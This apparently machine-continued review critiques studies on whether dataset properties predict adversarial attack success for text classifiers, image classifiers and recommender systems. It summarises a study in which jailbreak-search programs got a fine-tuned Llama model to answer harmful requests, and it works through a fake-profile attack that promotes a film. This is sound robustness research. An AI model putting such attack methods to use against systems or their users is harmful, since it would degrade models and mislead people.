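These errors are small compared with the differences between datasets. The published figures for BERT imply that attack success rates against it had a standard deviation of about 18 points. The root-mean-square error from always guessing the average would also be about 18 points, compared with 5.5 for the forest in interpolation and 6.3 in extrapolation. The forest's errors would be small enough to separate datasets that produce fragile models from those that produce sturdier ones.

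The R² of 0.995 for BART can't be right. The same table gives an explained variance score of 0.960, which can never be lower than R² because it is the same measure without the penalty for a constant error. The other BART figures suggest an R² of about 0.95. ELECTRA's results are also strange, because its predictor did better on unfamiliar corpora than on familiar ones.

The choice of predictor made little difference in interpolation for BERT and RoBERTa, but a great deal in extrapolation:

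| Model | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.885 | 0.394 | 0.871 |
| RoBERTa | 0.900 | 0.139 | 0.829 |
| ELECTRA | 0.864 | 0.450 | 0.348 |
| GPT-2 | 0.794 | 0.523 | −0.013 |
| BART | 0.813 | 0.423 | 0.743 |

For RoBERTa, gradient boosting had an R² of 0.959 in interpolation, close to the random forest's 0.972, but its mean absolute error rose from 2.8 points in interpolation to 17.6 on new corpora. A good interpolation score therefore did not guarantee accurate predictions on new corpora. The random forest, fitted to the same 13 features and rows, did stay accurate there, but someone who had fitted only gradient boosting would have concluded that dataset properties are poor predictors for new corpora.

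The extrapolation scores are probably less stable than they look. Dang and colleagues call the plus-or-minus value after each score a standard deviation, but it makes more sense as a variance, the square of a standard deviation. For gradient boosting on GPT-2, they print an interpolation R² of −0.468 ± 37.303. Since R² can't exceed 1, 200 values with an average of −0.468 can have a standard deviation of at most about 21. If the printed values are variances, the extrapolation R² for BERT, printed as 0.885 ± 0.033, has a standard deviation of about 0.18, and R² must have been much lower than average for some choices of test corpora.

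### Nine corpora, however many subsets

Two random samples of 900 Yelp reviews have similar review lengths, vocabularies and class separation, so models trained on them will probably be about equally easy to attack. The 55 or so rows from one corpus are more like repeated measurements of one dataset than independent cases.

This matters most in interpolation, where almost every test row has dozens of training rows from the same corpus. Suppose there were three corpora with average attack success rates of 40%, 60% and 80%, and that the subsets within each corpus varied around its average with a standard deviation of 4 points. A lookup table of the three averages would have an R² of 0.94, even though it contains no information about how class separation or vocabulary affects robustness. A decision tree can learn such a table without the corpus names, because text length and the number of classes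 identify most of the nine corpora. Dang and colleagues report no comparison with a lookup table, so their interpolation scores can't show that the features do more than identify the corpus.

The fixed test sets also make prediction easier. Every row from a corpus uses the same 100 texts, so any peculiarities of those texts affect the training and test rows alike. The predictor reproduces these effects, which lowers its measured error. If a model classifies 90 of the 100 texts correctly and an attack succeeds on 70% of those, the success rate on another 100 texts from the same corpus would typically differ by about 5 points through chance alone. Averaging four attacks reduces this difference by less than half, because all four use the same texts. Dang and colleagues assume that the test set is large enough to keep such variation small, but 100 texts is not very large. The interpolation error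 of 2.5 points for RoBERTa would probably be larger on new texts.

Extrapolation removes both shortcuts when a corpus is truly new, but the nine corpora are not all independent. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) derives both Amazon Full and Amazon Polarity from one collection of 34.7 million reviews. The two Yelp sets both come from the 2015 Yelp Dataset Challenge, according to *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?* (2017). If Yelp Full is in the test group and Yelp Polarity in the training group, the predictor's training data already covers reviews from the same source.

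Nine corpora can be divided into groups of five, two and two in 756 ways. In 380 of these, about half, at least one test corpus has its twin in the training group. Dang and colleagues don't state how many of these divisions they used, or whether they kept the twins together.

Attack results on one version of a corpus don't fully determine the results on the other, since a five-star task has more classes than a positive-or-negative one and attacks may succeed at a different rate. But four of the nine corpora consist of customer reviews, so even if both Yelp sets were in the test group, the predictor could have learned from Amazon reviews with two and with five classes. Holding out all four review corpora at once would be a stricter test, and closer to Dang's own example of extrapolation, from sentiment data to fake news.

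With only two test corpora, R² also depends heavily on how far apart their success rates are. Errors of 4.5 points on both give an R² of 0.95 if the rates are 40% and 80%, but −1.25 if they are 60% and 66%. The mean absolute error is more reliable here, and for the forest it was between 3.6 and 5.1 points on all five models.

The training group also has only five independent cases, the corpora, for 13 features. Many different formulas would fit the five corpus averages perfectly but give different predictions for a sixth corpus. This may be why linear regression worked nearly as well as the forest for BERT and failed for GPT-2.

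All the training sets have the same size, which limits the predictor's practical use. A company might have 50,000 labelled texts. The number of distinct tokens and the Calinski-Harabasz index both grow with the number of texts, so the features of the full dataset would fall far outside the range the predictor was fitted to. The company could compute the features on a sample of 900 texts instead, but the prediction would then be for a model trained on those 900 texts, not the model it intends to train on all 50,000.

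Dang and colleagues suggest selecting and pruning training data as a future application of the predictor. This would require accurate predictions within a corpus, such as ranking two versions of a dataset from before and after removing duplicates. Every score they report mixes differences within corpora with the much larger differences between them, so it is unclear whether the predictor can do this.

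### Do well-separated classes help or hurt?

To find out which features the forest relied on, Dang and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time across the rows and measured how much worse the predictions became. For BERT, the most important features were the Calinski-Harabasz index, the Fisher ratio and the number of distinct tokens. For RoBERTa, the mean distance between classes was also among the most important. They then traced how the predicted attack success rate changed with each feature. Datasets with more distinct tokens were associated with more robust models, and datasets with more classes with less robust ones. They attribute the vocabulary effect to diversity, since a model trained on more varied text should generalise better.

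The results for the two separation indices look contradictory at first. Robustness was higher when the Fisher ratio was low and when the Calinski-Harabasz index was high, although both normally rise as classes move apart. The Fisher ratio is

FR = S_B / S_W

where S_W adds up the squared distance from each text to the centre of its class, and S_B adds up, again over all texts, the squared distance from the centre of the text's class to the centre of the whole dataset. The standard Calinski-Harabasz index, as given in Lightning AI's *Calinski Harabasz Score*, a page of software documentation, is the same ratio with a correction for the number of texts N and the number of classes K:

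CHI = (S_B / S_W) × (N − K) / (K − 1)

The appendix to Dang's paper inverts the ratio in this formula, printing S_W / S_B instead of S_B / S_W. Four texts, two in class A and two in class B, are enough to show the effect if each text's embedding is a single number.

| | A at 1 and 3, B at 7 and 9 | A at 1 and 3, B at 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| S_W | 4 | 4 |
| S_B | 36 | 4 |
| Fisher ratio | 9 | 1 |
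| CHI, standard | 18 | 2 |
| CHI, as printed by Dang and colleagues | 0.22 | 2 |

As the classes move closer together, the Fisher ratio and the standard index fall, but the printed index rises. Under the printed definition, a low Fisher ratio and a high index both mean poorly separated classes, and the results agree. They also agree with a figure caption in the paper, which states that the dataset with more separated clusters gives the more vulnerable model.

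The inverted formula may be only an error in the write-up. An older documentation page for scikit-learn, a popular Python library, described the index as within-cluster over between-cluster dispersion (*sklearn.metrics.calinski_harabasz_score*). The current page correctly describes it as between-cluster over within-cluster dispersion (*calinski_harabasz_score*). If Dang and colleagues copied the older description but computed the index with standard software, their values would follow the standard formula.

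Even then, the two results can both be true, because the correction depends heavily on the number of classes. With 900 texts, the correction is 898 for two classes and 68 for fourteen. A two-class dataset with a Fisher ratio of 0.1 would therefore have a higher standard index (90) than a fourteen-class dataset with a ratio of 0.5 (34). The index partly measures how few classes there are, and it could correlate with robustness for that reason alone.

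The Fisher ratio doesn't have this ambiguity. Attack success rates were higher on datasets with better-separated classes, the opposite of what the theory of separation would suggest. Dang and colleagues describe this result as complementing earlier work that linked denser embeddings to greater robustness, though the two findings point in different directions. The result also conflicts with their explanation of the class-count effect. They say that with more classes the clusters overlap more and the models become less robust, but their Fisher ratio result would imply that overlap helps.

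The results probably conflict with theory partly because the distances are not comparable. The theorems concern the distance an attacker has to cover, while the Fisher ratio here uses distances in the embedding space of a separate sentence encoder. Replacing three words may move a text a long way or hardly at all in that space, and how far it moves has no fixed relation to the decision boundary of the model under attack.

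The nine corpora also differ in many ways. A sentence encoder should place sports news far from business news, but a good and a bad review of the same restaurant closer together, because they share most of their content. The Fisher ratio therefore probably separates topic tasks from sentiment tasks, which also differ in text length, number of classes and how many words indicate the class. Any of these differences could cause the effect attributed to class separation. A controlled test would change the separation of the classes within one corpus and leave the rest alone, as Ding and colleagues did with pixel values for images. Until someone does this, the negative effect of separation is best read as a correlation across a few corpora, and it is a poor basis for deciding how to collect data.

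### More than ten classes

Dang and colleagues looked for the causes of large errors by labeling the worst 30% of predictions and fitting a second model to distinguish them from the rest. The Davies-Bouldin index, the number of classes and the error rate of the small character-level network contributed most to that distinction. They also report that the original predictor performs poorly when there are more than ten classes, and suggest that extra classes complicate the decision boundary only up to some point.

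The datasets have 2, 4, 5, 10 or 14 classes, so "more than ten" means fourteen. The 14-class rows come from DBpedia and from versions of Banking77 and the emoji tweets whose classes were merged. Banking77 never appears with its original 77 classes, so the predictor is untested on the kind of dataset a bank would use to sort customers' questions by purpose, and the closest available evidence is unfavourable.

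### New models and adversarial training

The forest described so far must be fitted separately for each type of model. To see whether it could also work for a model it wasn't fitted to, Dang and colleagues trained the predictor on attack results from three models and tested it on a fourth.

| Model held out | R² | Explained variance | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.806 | 0.812 | 4.5 points |
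| DistilBERT | 0.621 | 0.790 | 7.5 points |
| RoBERTa | 0.782 | 0.918 | 5.2 points |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.740 | 0.760 | 4.9 points |

Explained variance ignores a constant error, so the gap between the first two columns implies that the predictions were off in one direction by an average of almost 5 points for RoBERTa and almost 7 for DistilBERT. On a new model, the predictor ranked the datasets better than it estimated their success rates, as one would expect when its inputs describe only the data. A few real attacks on the new model might be enough to estimate the shift and correct for it, though Dang and colleagues did not try this.

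The test is also fairly easy. DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa are compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so each held-out model was closely related to one of the three used in training. Dang and colleagues don't mention also holding out corpora, which would have tested the harder and more realistic case of a new model on new data.

Even two copies of the same model can differ in robustness if their earlier training differed. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) trains a classifier first on 12,000 texts on one subject, such as political bias, and then on 600 texts from the target task, such as hate speech. The 13 features would describe only the 600 texts, so a predictor that uses them would miss any effect of the first stage on attack success. Classifiers with earlier training on a related task are common in practice.

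For adversarial training, Dang and colleagues added perturbed texts to the training sets, then used a random forest fitted only to ordinary data to predict attack success rates for BERT and RoBERTa from the enlarged sets. The predicted rates fell in both interpolation and extrapolation, which is the right direction. However, they compare predictions with and without the perturbed texts and report no error against measured success rates, so we don't know whether the predicted drop was the right size.

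The drop may also come simply from a larger vocabulary. Misspelt words break into unusual fragments and synonyms add new words, so perturbed texts contain more distinct tokens, and the forest predicts greater robustness when the vocabulary is larger. If so, random misspellings that do nothing for robustness might lower the prediction just as much. A control with such misspellings would have tested this.

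### Since 2024

No published study appears to have replicated Dang's predictor, either on the original models or on larger ones, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use the same approach to predict attack success on unseen datasets for a current language model. The five original models are old for this field, and Dang and colleagues recommend the method as an additional tool for understanding robustness.

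*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest later work, though it does not cite Dang's paper. Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on six datasets. They then attacked it with three programs that search for wording that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a harmful answer, whereas Dang and colleagues counted wrong labels. The average success rate was 18.8% before fine-tuning. It rose to between 20.0% and 21.7% after fine-tuning on general instructions, engineering, law or cybersecurity, and to 42.5% and 61.7% after fine-tuning on two collections of harmful answers. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

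Pandey and colleagues also computed 13 features, though different ones, and correlated them with attack success. Attacks succeeded more often when responses were longer and when prompts and responses were more toxic, each with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The correlation was 0.714 for response length and −0.714 for the variety of words in the responses. These may be the same effect measured twice, because longer texts tend to repeat more of their words.

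Most of the correlation must come from the contrast between the two harmful datasets and the rest. The success rates move in steps of 1.25 points, which corresponds to 80 test requests, so the four harmless datasets differ by at most three requests under any one attack. A toxicity filter would separate the harmful datasets without any robustness predictor. Ranking the harmless datasets by their features is harder, and the study has too few cases to show whether it is possible. Pandey and colleagues made no predictions for unseen datasets and name this as future work.

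Their significance tests have the same weakness as Dang's 500 rows, because the results they count as separate observations are not independent. Six datasets and three attacks make 18 results, but the three attacks on each dataset share one fine-tuned model and one set of features. The reported p-value of 0.0009 for the correlation of 0.714 is what the usual formula gives for 18 observations. With six observations, it gives about 0.11.

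## Do dataset properties predict robustness for image classifiers?

The evidence for image classifiers is weaker than for text. Nobody appears to have built an image version of Dang's predictor, fitted to many datasets and tested on new ones. Researchers have instead checked whether individual properties correlate with the damage that attacks do. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) tested the most developed candidate, label sharpness, on eleven datasets. Label sharpness correlates moderately at best with attack damage, and much of the correlation seems to come from a difference between medical images and ordinary photographs.

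### Label sharpness

Label sharpness measures how similar two images can be while having different labels. With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, the formula is

label sharpness = the largest value of (difference in label) / (distance between the images), over all pairs

The distance is the straight-line distance between the two images' pixel values. Two images with the same label score zero, so label sharpness equals 1 divided by the smallest distance between images of different classes. It is the reciprocal of the class separation in the earlier theorems.

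For example, a dataset might contain four images of two pixels each. P (0, 0) and Q (0.3, 0) show healthy tissue, while R (0.3, 0.4) and S (0.9, 0.8) show tumours.

| Pair | Distance | 1 / distance |
|---|---|---|
| P and R | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| P and S | 1.20 | 0.8 |
| Q and R | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Q and S | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The label sharpness is 2.5, from Q and R. If a second scan of P at (0, 0.01) were labelled "tumour" by mistake, the label sharpness would jump to 100, because the two scans are only 0.01 apart. In a training set of 1,000 images, one wrong label would hardly change the trained model, but it would raise the label sharpness 40-fold. An exact duplicate with the wrong label would make the label sharpness infinite.

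Konz and Mazurowski compute the measure on 1,000 randomly chosen images, half from each class, which takes less than a second. Most isolated labelling mistakes don't affect the estimate, because the sample usually leaves them out. For example, if each class has 5,000 images and the dataset contains one mislabelled near-duplicate, a sample has a 1% chance of including both members of the pair. When it does, the estimate is far too high. A low percentile of the distances would be more stable than the minimum.

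Label errors are a practical concern. The eleven datasets include SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. *SORA* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, left SVHN out of its experiments because of label noise. Data preparation also matters. For the breast and brain tumour scans, Konz and Mazurowski counted a slice as healthy only if it was at least five slices away from any slice with a tumour. Keeping the slices in between would have given nearly identical images opposite labels and probably made the measured sharpness much higher for the same patients and disease.

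### A lower bound on robustness

Konz and Mazurowski also prove a theorem that links label sharpness to the distance an attacker has to cover. It assumes a smooth model, meaning that some constant K_f limits how much the output can change per unit of distance. The argument has three steps:

1. An attack has to erase the model's margin M, the gap between its score for the correct class and its score for the runner-up. With a smooth model, this takes a distance of at least M / (√2 · K_f).
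2. As the training set grows, any new image lies closer and closer to a training image whose label the model has learned exactly. K_f therefore approaches the label sharpness, K.
3. Replacing K_f with K gives an expected distance of at least a constant times 1/K.

A model can be much more robust than its lower bound guarantees, so the bounds don't reliably predict which of two models is more robust. Suppose two models each have a margin of 1, and their datasets have a label sharpness of 1 and 2. The bounds are then about 0.71 and 0.35. Actual distances of 0.8 and 5 would satisfy both bounds, but the model whose dataset has sharper labels would be the more robust one.

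The second step is also doubtful in practice. The gap between a new image and its nearest training image shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training images and d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. When d is 12, halving the gap takes 4,096 times as many images. Konz and Mazurowski's training sets range from 500 to 1,750 images, an increase that shortens the gap by only about 10%.

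Another problem with the second step is that it compares only images that could occur naturally. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge in a footnote that an attacked image is usually not one of these. A network's output can vary smoothly between real scans and still change abruptly in the directions an attacker chooses.

Konz and Mazurowski's own figures suggest that this happens. They report a label sharpness of about 0.00025 for medical datasets and 0.0001 for natural ones. These values are too small for the 0-to-1 pixel scale they describe. On that scale, two images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours can be at most 388 apart, so the sharpness can't be below 0.0026. The reported values fit a scale of 0 to 255. On that scale, the closest medical images of different classes are about 4,000 apart, and the bound for a fully confident prediction is about 2,800. An attacker would have to change every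 pixel value by at least 7 to reach that bound, yet Konz and Mazurowski report that changes of 2 make predictions on medical images completely unreliable. The trained networks must be much less smooth than the labels, so the bound does not hold for them in the form that uses K.

### Eleven datasets, six networks

The theorem still suggests a correlation, which Konz and Mazurowski tested for on seven medical and four natural image datasets. The medical tasks are to detect brain tumours, breast cancer, prostate cancer risk, bleeding in the brain, fluid around the lungs, abnormal bones and joints, and knee arthritis. The natural datasets are ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST, with two classes drawn at random for each of five runs.

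They trained three ResNet and three VGG networks on each dataset, at six training-set sizes, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. They set that amount to 1, 2, 4 or 8 out of 255 and measured damage as the increase in loss, averaged over the training-set sizes.

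Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line through the same points accounts for.

| Network | Correlation, weakest attack | Share of variation | Correlation, strongest attack | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 59% | 0.54 | 29% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.48 | 23% | 0.18 | 3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.55 | 30% | 0.34 | 12% |
| VGG-13 | 0.47 | 22% | 0.39 | 15% |
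| VGG-16 | 0.63 | 40% | 0.58 | 34% |
| VGG-19 | 0.61 | 37% | 0.57 | 32% |

Across the six networks and four strengths, the average share is 28%. These figures are also optimistic for a predictor, because each line is scored on the same datasets it was fitted to. With only eleven datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, and 8 of the 24 do.

### Medical images against photographs

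Medical datasets have both sharper labels and larger losses under attack. A small tumour can change a scan's label while most of the image stays the same, whereas photographs of two classes such as trucks and frogs differ almost everywhere. When one group of datasets is higher on both measures, the correlation across all the datasets will be positive even if label sharpness is unrelated to robustness within each group.

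The appendix to Konz and Mazurowski's paper gives the correlations within each group. For an attack of 2/255, they are:

| Network | All eleven datasets | Seven medical | Four natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.70 | 0.53 | −0.42 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.37 | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.48 | 0.28 | −0.41 |
| VGG-13 | 0.47 | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| VGG-16 | 0.64 | 0.71 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.36 |

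Among the natural datasets, all 24 correlations are negative, from −0.24 to −0.66, so datasets with sharper labels tended to suffer less damage. This is the opposite of what the theorem suggests, though four datasets are too few to establish a trend in either direction. Among the medical datasets, the correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71. For the VGG networks, they stay between 0.49 and 0.71 at every attack strength, which may be a real effect. No correlation within either group is significant at the 5% level if each dataset counts once.

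There is little evidence that label sharpness does more than distinguish medical images from natural ones, and a user already knows which kind a dataset contains. To show that the measure is useful, someone would have to compare it with a predictor whose only input is whether the images are medical or natural. Konz and Mazurowski report no such comparison.

Part of the gap between the groups may come from the number of colour channels, which Konz and Mazurowski left as it was in each dataset. Radiology images are normally grey. Converting a grey image to colour by copying its channel three times multiplies every distance by √3 and divides the label sharpness by the same factor. If the natural images were already in colour, the typical medical value would fall from 2.5 times the natural one to about 1.4 times. Konz and Mazurowski describe the measure as unaffected by the channel count, but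 that can only be true of the ranking of datasets, and only if all of them change together.

They also tried a dataset from a third domain, colour photographs of skin lesions. Its label sharpness was at the upper end of the range for natural-image datasets and below that of every radiology dataset, so they expected its models' robustness to fall between those of the two groups. It did for some networks, but for others it was close to that of the natural-image models. This was a lenient test, because label sharpness near the natural-image range was compatible with either result.

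A stricter test would keep the images fixed and change only the labels. Konz and Mazurowski did this once, but they measured only performance on unattacked images. On the same brain scans, label sharpness was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for detecting any type of bleeding and 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ for detecting epidural bleeding, so the second task should have been easier. All six networks were more accurate on it. However, their theory is about loss, which was lower on the second task for only four of the networks, although they report that it was lower for all six. Repeating the experiment with attacks would show whether label sharpness affects robustness when the type of image is held constant.

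### When the attack is stronger

FGSM is a weak attack because it takes a single step and doesn't check the result. No published study appears to have repeated the label sharpness experiment with a stronger attack, which would probably leave almost no variation in robustness to predict among ordinary networks.

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack, the package of four attacks described earlier, to test networks on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. At a strength of 4/255, the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks fell to 0.04% or less on every dataset. Always predicting 0% accuracy would therefore have been off by at most 0.04 percentage points, without using any information about the data.

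Networks adversarially trained on the same datasets did differ. The accuracies below are averages over the classes, and the last column gives the attack success rate calculated from these averages.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Approximate attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.1% | 57.5% | 24% |
| Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% | 19% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% | 13% |
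| Chest X-rays | 83.7% | 73.9% | 12% |
| Abdominal CT | 73.7% | 67.9% | 8% |

The attack was about three times as successful on the tissue slides as on the CT images, and a useful predictor would explain this difference. Clean accuracy doesn't, since the two datasets are only 2.4 points apart. Mouton and colleagues did not compute label sharpness, and five datasets would be too few to fit a predictor anyway.

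They mainly asked whether medical images contain non-robust features, the fragile but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. A network trained only on such patterns reached 59% accuracy on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on the chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The strength of these patterns is arguably a property of the dataset and might predict vulnerability. But measuring it would take more work than attacking the test set directly, because it means repeating Ilyas's experiment, which requires training two networks and attacking a whole training set.

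### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is another property that can be measured without a trained model. If a dataset consisted of photographs of one cup on a turntable, each image would contain thousands of numbers, but only the cup's angle would vary, so the intrinsic dimension would be 1. Estimators are based on the distances between images. When the radius around an image doubles, the number of other images within it roughly doubles if the dimension is 1, and grows about 1,000-fold if the dimension is 10. Konz and Mazurowski estimate the dimension from the distances to each image's 20 nearest neighbours, without using the labels.

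Theory gives a reason to expect a link between intrinsic dimension and robustness. According to *GradID* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks, Amsaleg and colleagues proved that for nearest-neighbour classifiers the expected size of the perturbation needed to change a label is inversely proportional to the intrinsic dimension, so doubling the dimension would halve that size. However, the proof does not cover neural networks, and Konz and Mazurowski relate the dimension to the loss on clean images, not to the damage from attacks.

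The measure also varies little between datasets. The estimated dimension is about 12 for the skin lesions and between 15 and 17 for both CIFAR-10 and the study's own chest X-rays. A formula based on dimension alone would therefore predict nearly the same robustness for CIFAR-10 and the chest X-rays.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined 18 networks for CIFAR-10, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to 71%. The images in each class have a dimension of about 10 or 20, depending on the estimator. This dimension describes only the data, so it is the same for all 18 networks. A formula based only on dataset properties like this one would miss the differences in robustness between the networks.

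A dimension measured on the network did vary with robustness. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured the dimension of the resulting set of images. It was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for a network with 0% accuracy under attack, and about 250 for the most robust networks. If an image can change in almost any direction and still be classified as a cat, the region of "cat" images lies close to every other image, so an attacker needs only a small change to reach it. This measure could help to explain robustness, but it is a poor way to avoid testing because it requires a trained network and a search much like an attack for every sample.

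### Image size and contrast

*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) tested whether a simple property, image size, affects robustness to adversarial attacks. Pan and Zufelt resized the images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, trained a network on each version and ran four attacks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, undefended networks were most robust when trained on the smallest images (14 × 14), with one exception. On CIFAR-100, networks were most robust at the original 32 × 32, probably because shrinking the images made the 100 similar classes too hard to learn. On ImageNet, accuracy was between 0% and 3.1% under every attack, so Pan and Zufelt drew no conclusion about size.

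Compressing the images before classification, as a defence, changed the pattern. Larger images were then usually more robust against weak attacks, but their accuracy fell faster as the attacks grew stronger. Against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, accuracy with the defence hardly depended on the permitted attack strength. A predictor that uses image size would therefore also need the attack and the defence as inputs.

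Pan and Zufelt also halved and doubled the contrast. Higher contrast usually gave more robust networks, which agrees with Ding's results on saturation. On MNIST, clean accuracy differed by less than half a point across the three versions, but under the strongest FGSM attack, accuracy on the low-contrast version was 33 points lower than on the others. This is partly because halving the contrast halves the differences between pixels, so an attack of fixed size is twice as large relative to them.

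Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) got clearer results on image size in a larger study, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution images to four sizes and trained 192 networks on three datasets, including adversarially trained networks and classifiers built on CLIP, a vision transformer. They used an iterative attack to find the smallest mean squared change that defeats a network on 90% of the images. The table shows the most robust network at each size, with the change converted to a typical amount per pixel value, out of 255.

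| Dataset | 64 × 64 images | 400 × 400 images | Fall in mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 15-fold |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6-fold |
| AI-generated images, by generator | 2.1 | 0.4 | 23-fold |

On the food photographs, all 16 combinations of network and defence became easier to attack with each increase in image size. The CLIP classifiers followed the same trend, although their images were always resized to 224 × 224 before entering the network, so the number of network inputs can't be the cause for them.

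Neither intrinsic dimension nor label sharpness would have predicted that robustness would fall 6-fold on one dataset and 23-fold on another. According to Konz and Mazurowski, resizing barely affects intrinsic dimension, and it multiplies the label sharpness of every dataset by the same factor.

The theory of small regions is no better at predicting robustness. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if each class occupies a small share of the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that this share shrinks as images get larger, yet the trained networks became easier to attack. The theorem allows this, because meeting a necessary condition does not guarantee robustness.

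Image size is easy to measure and has a consistent effect on robustness, but the choice of network matters more. On the food photographs at 64 × 64, the change needed to defeat the most robust network was about 160 times as large as for the least robust one. Between the smallest and largest images, the change needed differed by a factor of 6.

### Corruptions

No published study appears to have tested whether label sharpness or intrinsic dimension predicts accuracy under corruption, such as blur or noise, for either convolutional networks or vision transformers. The measurements for such a test are becoming available. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines a standard set of corruptions for medical images and uses it to test several common models on MedMNIST.

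Mouton and colleagues' results on corrupted images suggest that a predictor would again have to take into account how the network was trained. On the tissue slides, corruption reduced average accuracy to 25% for the ordinary network and 46% for the adversarially trained one. On the retinal scans, the figures were 28% and 61%.

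## Do dataset properties predict attacks on recommender systems?

For recommender systems, properties of the data account for most of the variation in how well attacks work, but nobody has shown that they can predict how well attacks will work on a new dataset. In *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*, Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) simulated 97,200 attacks and found that six properties account for over 65% of the variation within each dataset. That figure measures how well a formula fits the same attacks used to estimate its coefficients.

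### Attacks through the training data

Collaborative filtering recommends items by looking for patterns in a table of users and their ratings. Suppose a small film site has this table:

| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | – | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| Cleo | 5 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Dan | 2 | – | – | – | – |

Ana and Cleo both gave film A five stars, so a simple recommender might use Ana's ratings to predict Cleo's. Of the films Cleo hasn't rated, Ana liked D best, so the system recommends D. An attacker who wants to promote film E can open an account and give A, B and E ratings of 5, 3 and 5. The fake user also agrees with Cleo, so the system averages Ana's and the fake user's ratings for E, and its predicted score rises from 2 to 3.5. This is higher than D's score of 3, so the system now recommends E to Cleo.

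*PORE* (2023), a paper on defences, calls such attacks data poisoning, and the version with hand-made fake profiles is also known as a shilling attack. These attacks alter the training data, while the text and image attacks in earlier sections altered an input to a finished model. Cleo's recommendation changed even though her own ratings didn't. One fake profile can affect many users at once, and every test requires recomputing or retraining the recommender on the poisoned table. Recommendations also have no correct label to check against, so testers measure how often the promoted item appears in people's recommendations.

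Dataset properties are more directly connected to robustness here because the fake ratings compete with genuine ones in the same table that the properties describe.

### Six properties of a ratings table

In *Impact of data characteristics on recommender systems performance*, Adomavicius and Zhang (2012) drew many samples from ratings datasets and used regression to relate the accuracy of recommenders to properties of the samples. Deldjoo and colleagues adopted this method to relate the effect of attacks to the same kind of properties. Merra, one of Deldjoo's three co-authors, gives the formulas and the full regression tables in a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021).

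| Property | Definition | Value for the film site |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Users × items | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Shape | Users / items | 4 / 5 = 0.8 |
| Density | Ratings / (users × items) | 10 / 20 = 0.5 |
| Item Gini index | How unevenly ratings are spread over items | 0.23 |
| User Gini index | How unevenly ratings are spread over users | 0.20 |
| Rating spread | Standard deviation of the ratings | 1.33 |

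The regressions use the base-10 logarithm of size, shape and density, with size first divided by 1,000. To compute the item Gini index, sort the n items from least to most rated and let sᵢ be the share of all ratings that item i received:

Gini = 1 − 2 × the sum of sᵢ × (n + 1 − i) / (n + 1)

The five films have 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 ratings, so their shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the weights run from 5/6 down to 1/6. The weighted sum of the shares is 0.383 and the index is 0.23. If every film had two ratings, the index would be 0.

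### The simulated attacks

The ratings came from ML-20M (films), Yelp (businesses) and LFM-1b (musical artists, with play counts converted to ratings). From each dataset, Deldjoo and colleagues drew 600 random samples of between 100 and 2,500 users and as many items. They tested three recommenders:

- User-kNN predicts a rating from the 40 most similar users.
- Item-kNN predicts it from the 40 most similar items.
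- Matrix factorisation learns a list of 100 numbers for each user and each item, and combines the two lists into a predicted rating.

The six attack strategies differ in how they fill the rest of the fake profile. For example, the random attack uses ratings near the overall average, the average attack uses ratings near each item's own average, and the bandwagon attack adds high ratings for popular items. The number of fake users was 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the number of real users. Three datasets, three recommenders, six strategies and three attack sizes make 162 cases, and 600 samples for each case make 97,200 simulations.

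The attack effect is the increase in the share of users who see a target item in their top ten. If 2% of users saw it before the attack and 60% afterwards, the effect is 58 percentage points. Merra reports the regressions only for the 1% attacks, because the larger ones worked in every condition and left less to explain.

### What the regressions found

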